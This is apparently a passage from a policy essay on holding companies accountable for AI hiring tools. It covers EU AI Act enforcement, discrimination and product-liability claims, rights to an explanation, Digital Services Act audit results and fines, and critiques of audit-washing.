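Suppose the employer's auditor traces the problem to a new version of the language model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the model's provider, evaluate the model, require changes, and restrict the model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information. The rules cover providers based outside the EU, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

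The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A model provider with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. Integrators also have a right under the AI Act to complain to the AI Office about a model provider, and they could attach the audit to their complaint.

The integrator would still have to identify a duty that the provider broke. The provider's duties cover documentation, information for integrators and, for the most capable models, systemic risks. No general rule requires a model to rank men and women equally. The complaint would be much stronger if the provider had known about the bias and left it out of the documentation than if nobody had tested for it.

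### What a finding is worth in court

#### Discrimination claims

EU law on sex discrimination already helps an applicant whose evidence is incomplete. If she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. In the original example, the screener selected 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women. The 95% interval for the impact ratio (the women's selection rate divided by the men's) runs from 0.57 to 0.95, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The employer could still argue that the job justified its selection criteria.

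The ratio is much weaker evidence about any one woman. If the screener had passed women at the men's rate of 30%, it would have passed 90 instead of 66. The other 24 are among the 234 women it rejected, so a randomly chosen rejected woman had about a 10% chance of being one of them, assuming the men and women were equally well qualified. To show that she should have passed, an applicant needs evidence about her own CV, such as the parser's mistake in application 5127.

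A rejected job applicant can use an audit only if she knows it exists. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose any information could count against the employer. A published audit may therefore help her more than a better one that the employer keeps private. An annual audit may also come too late, because the deadline for a discrimination claim can be only a few months.

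#### The revised Product Liability Directive

Under product liability law, a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring their laws into line. Older products remain under the previous rules.

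The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use for work. Discrimination and lost earnings are not by themselves grounds for a claim, so a woman who missed an interview because of the CV screener would normally have to rely on discrimination law. If the same language model were part of a product for calculating drug doses, a patient who received a harmful dose could claim under the directive.

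The patient could sue the maker of the finished product and the maker of any defective component that made the product defective. This could include the model provider if the product's manufacturer integrated the model or authorised someone else to do so. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can divide the cost among themselves. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as its manufacturer. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by software updates under their control, so a favourable audit of an earlier version is a weak defence if a later update caused the injury.

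The directive also makes audit reports easier to obtain. A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. The court can make a similar presumption when a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

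### What an applicant can find out

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The employer would have to explain what part the CV screener played and the main elements of the decision. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, though it did not postpone Article 86 directly. An applicant therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86 against an employer before December 2027.

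A job applicant may have a right to an explanation under data protection law if the decision was fully automated. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a CV score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

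For application 5127, a useful explanation would give the applicant her score and the cut-off and mention the parser's mistake. A statement that the company considers experience and qualifications would not help her. The employer can give this useful explanation only if it kept the records and the integrator cooperates. Auditors can test this beforehand by selecting a few rejected applicants and asking the employer to explain each decision.

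### What followed from audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides some evidence of what happens after compulsory audits. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to commission an independent audit every year. The auditors examine content moderation, advertising and the risks of recommendation algorithms, among other things.

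Most platforms did badly in their Digital Services Act audits. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the reports on 18 of 19 services in 2024 included negative conclusions, with Wikipedia the only exception. In 2025, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and Stripchat received a fully positive one. The results for individual obligations look much better. KPMG (2026) found that the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%.

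These figures are compatible because a single failed obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have a 95% chance of failing at least one. A regulator therefore learns little from the overall opinion and has to look at the individual failures. New platforms joined in the second year, so it is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better compliance. KPMG notes that the Commission's investigations still limited the auditors' overall conclusions.

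A platform that does not get a fully positive opinion has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects one, it must explain why and describe any alternative measures. It must send the reports to the Commission and the national regulator and publish them, although it may remove confidential information. This provides some of the discussion that Kun considers part of accountability, but a company can still publish an explanation and change very little.

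eucrim reports that the Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in the first decision of its kind under the DSA, partly because X's blue check marks misled users about which accounts it had verified. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to properly assess and reduce the risks of illegal products. TikTok avoided a fine over its advertising records by making binding commitments.

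The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, TikTok in February 2024 and AliExpress in March 2024, before the first audit reports were published, so the audits did not start these cases. The reports may have provided evidence later, but the AliExpress decision also drew on the company's own risk assessments and its answers to the Commission's questions.

Penalties also do not repair a system immediately. AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*. A board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide, so its decision would be due around 20 December. AliExpress will then get more time to carry out the plan.

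### Which audits led to change

Birhane and colleagues compared academic audits with work by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. They found that AI audits rarely led to concrete changes such as product recalls, redesigns or new rules. Journalists had the greatest effect. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement that made Facebook stop using an audience-selection tool for housing adverts. They also helped end the use of a donor-liver allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners also succeeded in court. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an order stopping welfare cuts that an algorithm had determined for people with developmental disabilities.

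According to Birhane and colleagues, effective auditors named a specific system, demanded specific changes and took their findings to people who could use them. Many academic audits stopped after measuring the problem. Only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms mentioned accountability. An audit's target, aims and communication mattered more than its timing or the type of auditor.

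The audit that HireVue commissioned from ORCAA was criticised as too general to support specific demands. HireVue did not announce that it would stop using facial analysis until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between journalists and consultants. Birhane and colleagues chose two of the most prominent news organisations, while consultants and law firms often keep their work confidential, so any changes they bring about may not be visible to outsiders. The study also did not compare similar audits with and without specific demands, so it cannot show that the demands caused the changes. Still, an auditor of the CV screener loses little by being specific. A recommendation to correct the parser by 1 March and reread 234 applications is easier to enforce than a warning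 that some risk of bias remains.

### Who should answer for the result

Some argue that the deployer alone should answer for the system's results. The employer chose the CV screener, decides how to use it and is the only company the applicant knows. An applicant should not have to work out whether the parser or the model caused her rejection before she can complain. A local regulator can also reach the employer more easily than a model provider in another country. Full responsibility also gives the employer a strong reason to choose suppliers carefully and demand good contract terms.

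The opposing view is that each company should answer for the risks it controls. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that rules aimed only at users make them liable for risks they may be unable to understand or control. Microsoft funded the paper and, as a major AI supplier, might have to accept more responsibility under this approach. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, also warns that small businesses may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every problem in products built on other companies' systems. Brown wants information passed back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix a fault.

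Cost is a good reason to involve suppliers. Suppose 10,000 employers use products built on the same faulty model, and each spends €500 a month having recruiters reread CVs. Together they spend €5 million a month, while the model provider could correct the fault once for €100,000. If a rule held only the employers responsible, the provider would have little reason to correct it unless enough customers threatened to leave.

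Dividing responsibility by control also works poorly when harm results from a combination of two companies' changes. In the earlier test of two changes, the women's impact ratio fell to 0.74 only when the new model and the new instructions were used together. Each company could argue that its own change was harmless. Hopkins and colleagues call this problem "dispersed responsibility". An auditor can show that the combination caused the fall, but she cannot decide how to divide liability between the companies.

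The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate the applicant's claim from the division of costs. The employer could be fully liable to her and then recover a share from its suppliers, much as companies can in product liability cases. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes something close to this, keeping the user as the main responsible party but also holding suppliers accountable according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Recovering costs this way would work only if the employer could obtain the evidence and afford to pursue a large supplier.

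US courts have begun to consider the vendor's role too. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed part of *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed on the theory that a company selling screening software can be liable as an agent of the employers that use it. The ruling did not decide whether Workday's software had discriminated.

### Whether audits give companies cover

Critics call it "audit-washing" when a company uses an audit to look responsible without changing much. Birhane and colleagues report that HireVue was criticised for misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis. HireVue had also set the audit's scope. The problem can persist when audits are compulsory, since an employer can publish a very low impact ratio and still comply with New York's hiring law.

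Similar concerns arise in supply chains outside AI. Brown describes a 2021 Brazilian police investigation into illegally mined gold that may have ended up in phones, tablets and games consoles. Technology companies had supplier codes and audit processes, but these did not reliably keep such gold out. Apple responded that it had directed the removal of more than 150 smelters and refineries from its supply chain since 2009, so its checks had at least some consequences.

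Regulators can also cite an unfinished audit as a reason to withhold documents. The European Commission refused a request for a platform's DSA risk assessment, and later told the European Ombudsman that it had needed to protect an ongoing audit. The Ombudsman was not convinced that this justified a general presumption against disclosure, and closed the case with a finding of maladministration.

The best reply to the critics is that an audit creates evidence that may later be used against the company. A company with an audit report of bias in its files cannot easily claim it did not know about the problem, and a court may order it to disclose the report. Auditors also sometimes criticize the companies that pay them, as in 2025, when 19 platforms received negative opinions in their DSA audits. The law set most of the criteria and required publication, so the platforms could not simply drop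 an embarrassing question or hide the result.

Voluntary audits need similar conditions to keep companies from using them to deflect criticism. The contract for an audit of the CV screener could set the criteria before testing begins, require publication of the conclusion whatever it is, and give the integrator a deadline for answering each recommendation. An employer considering the product could then ask which recommendations the integrator rejected, and why.
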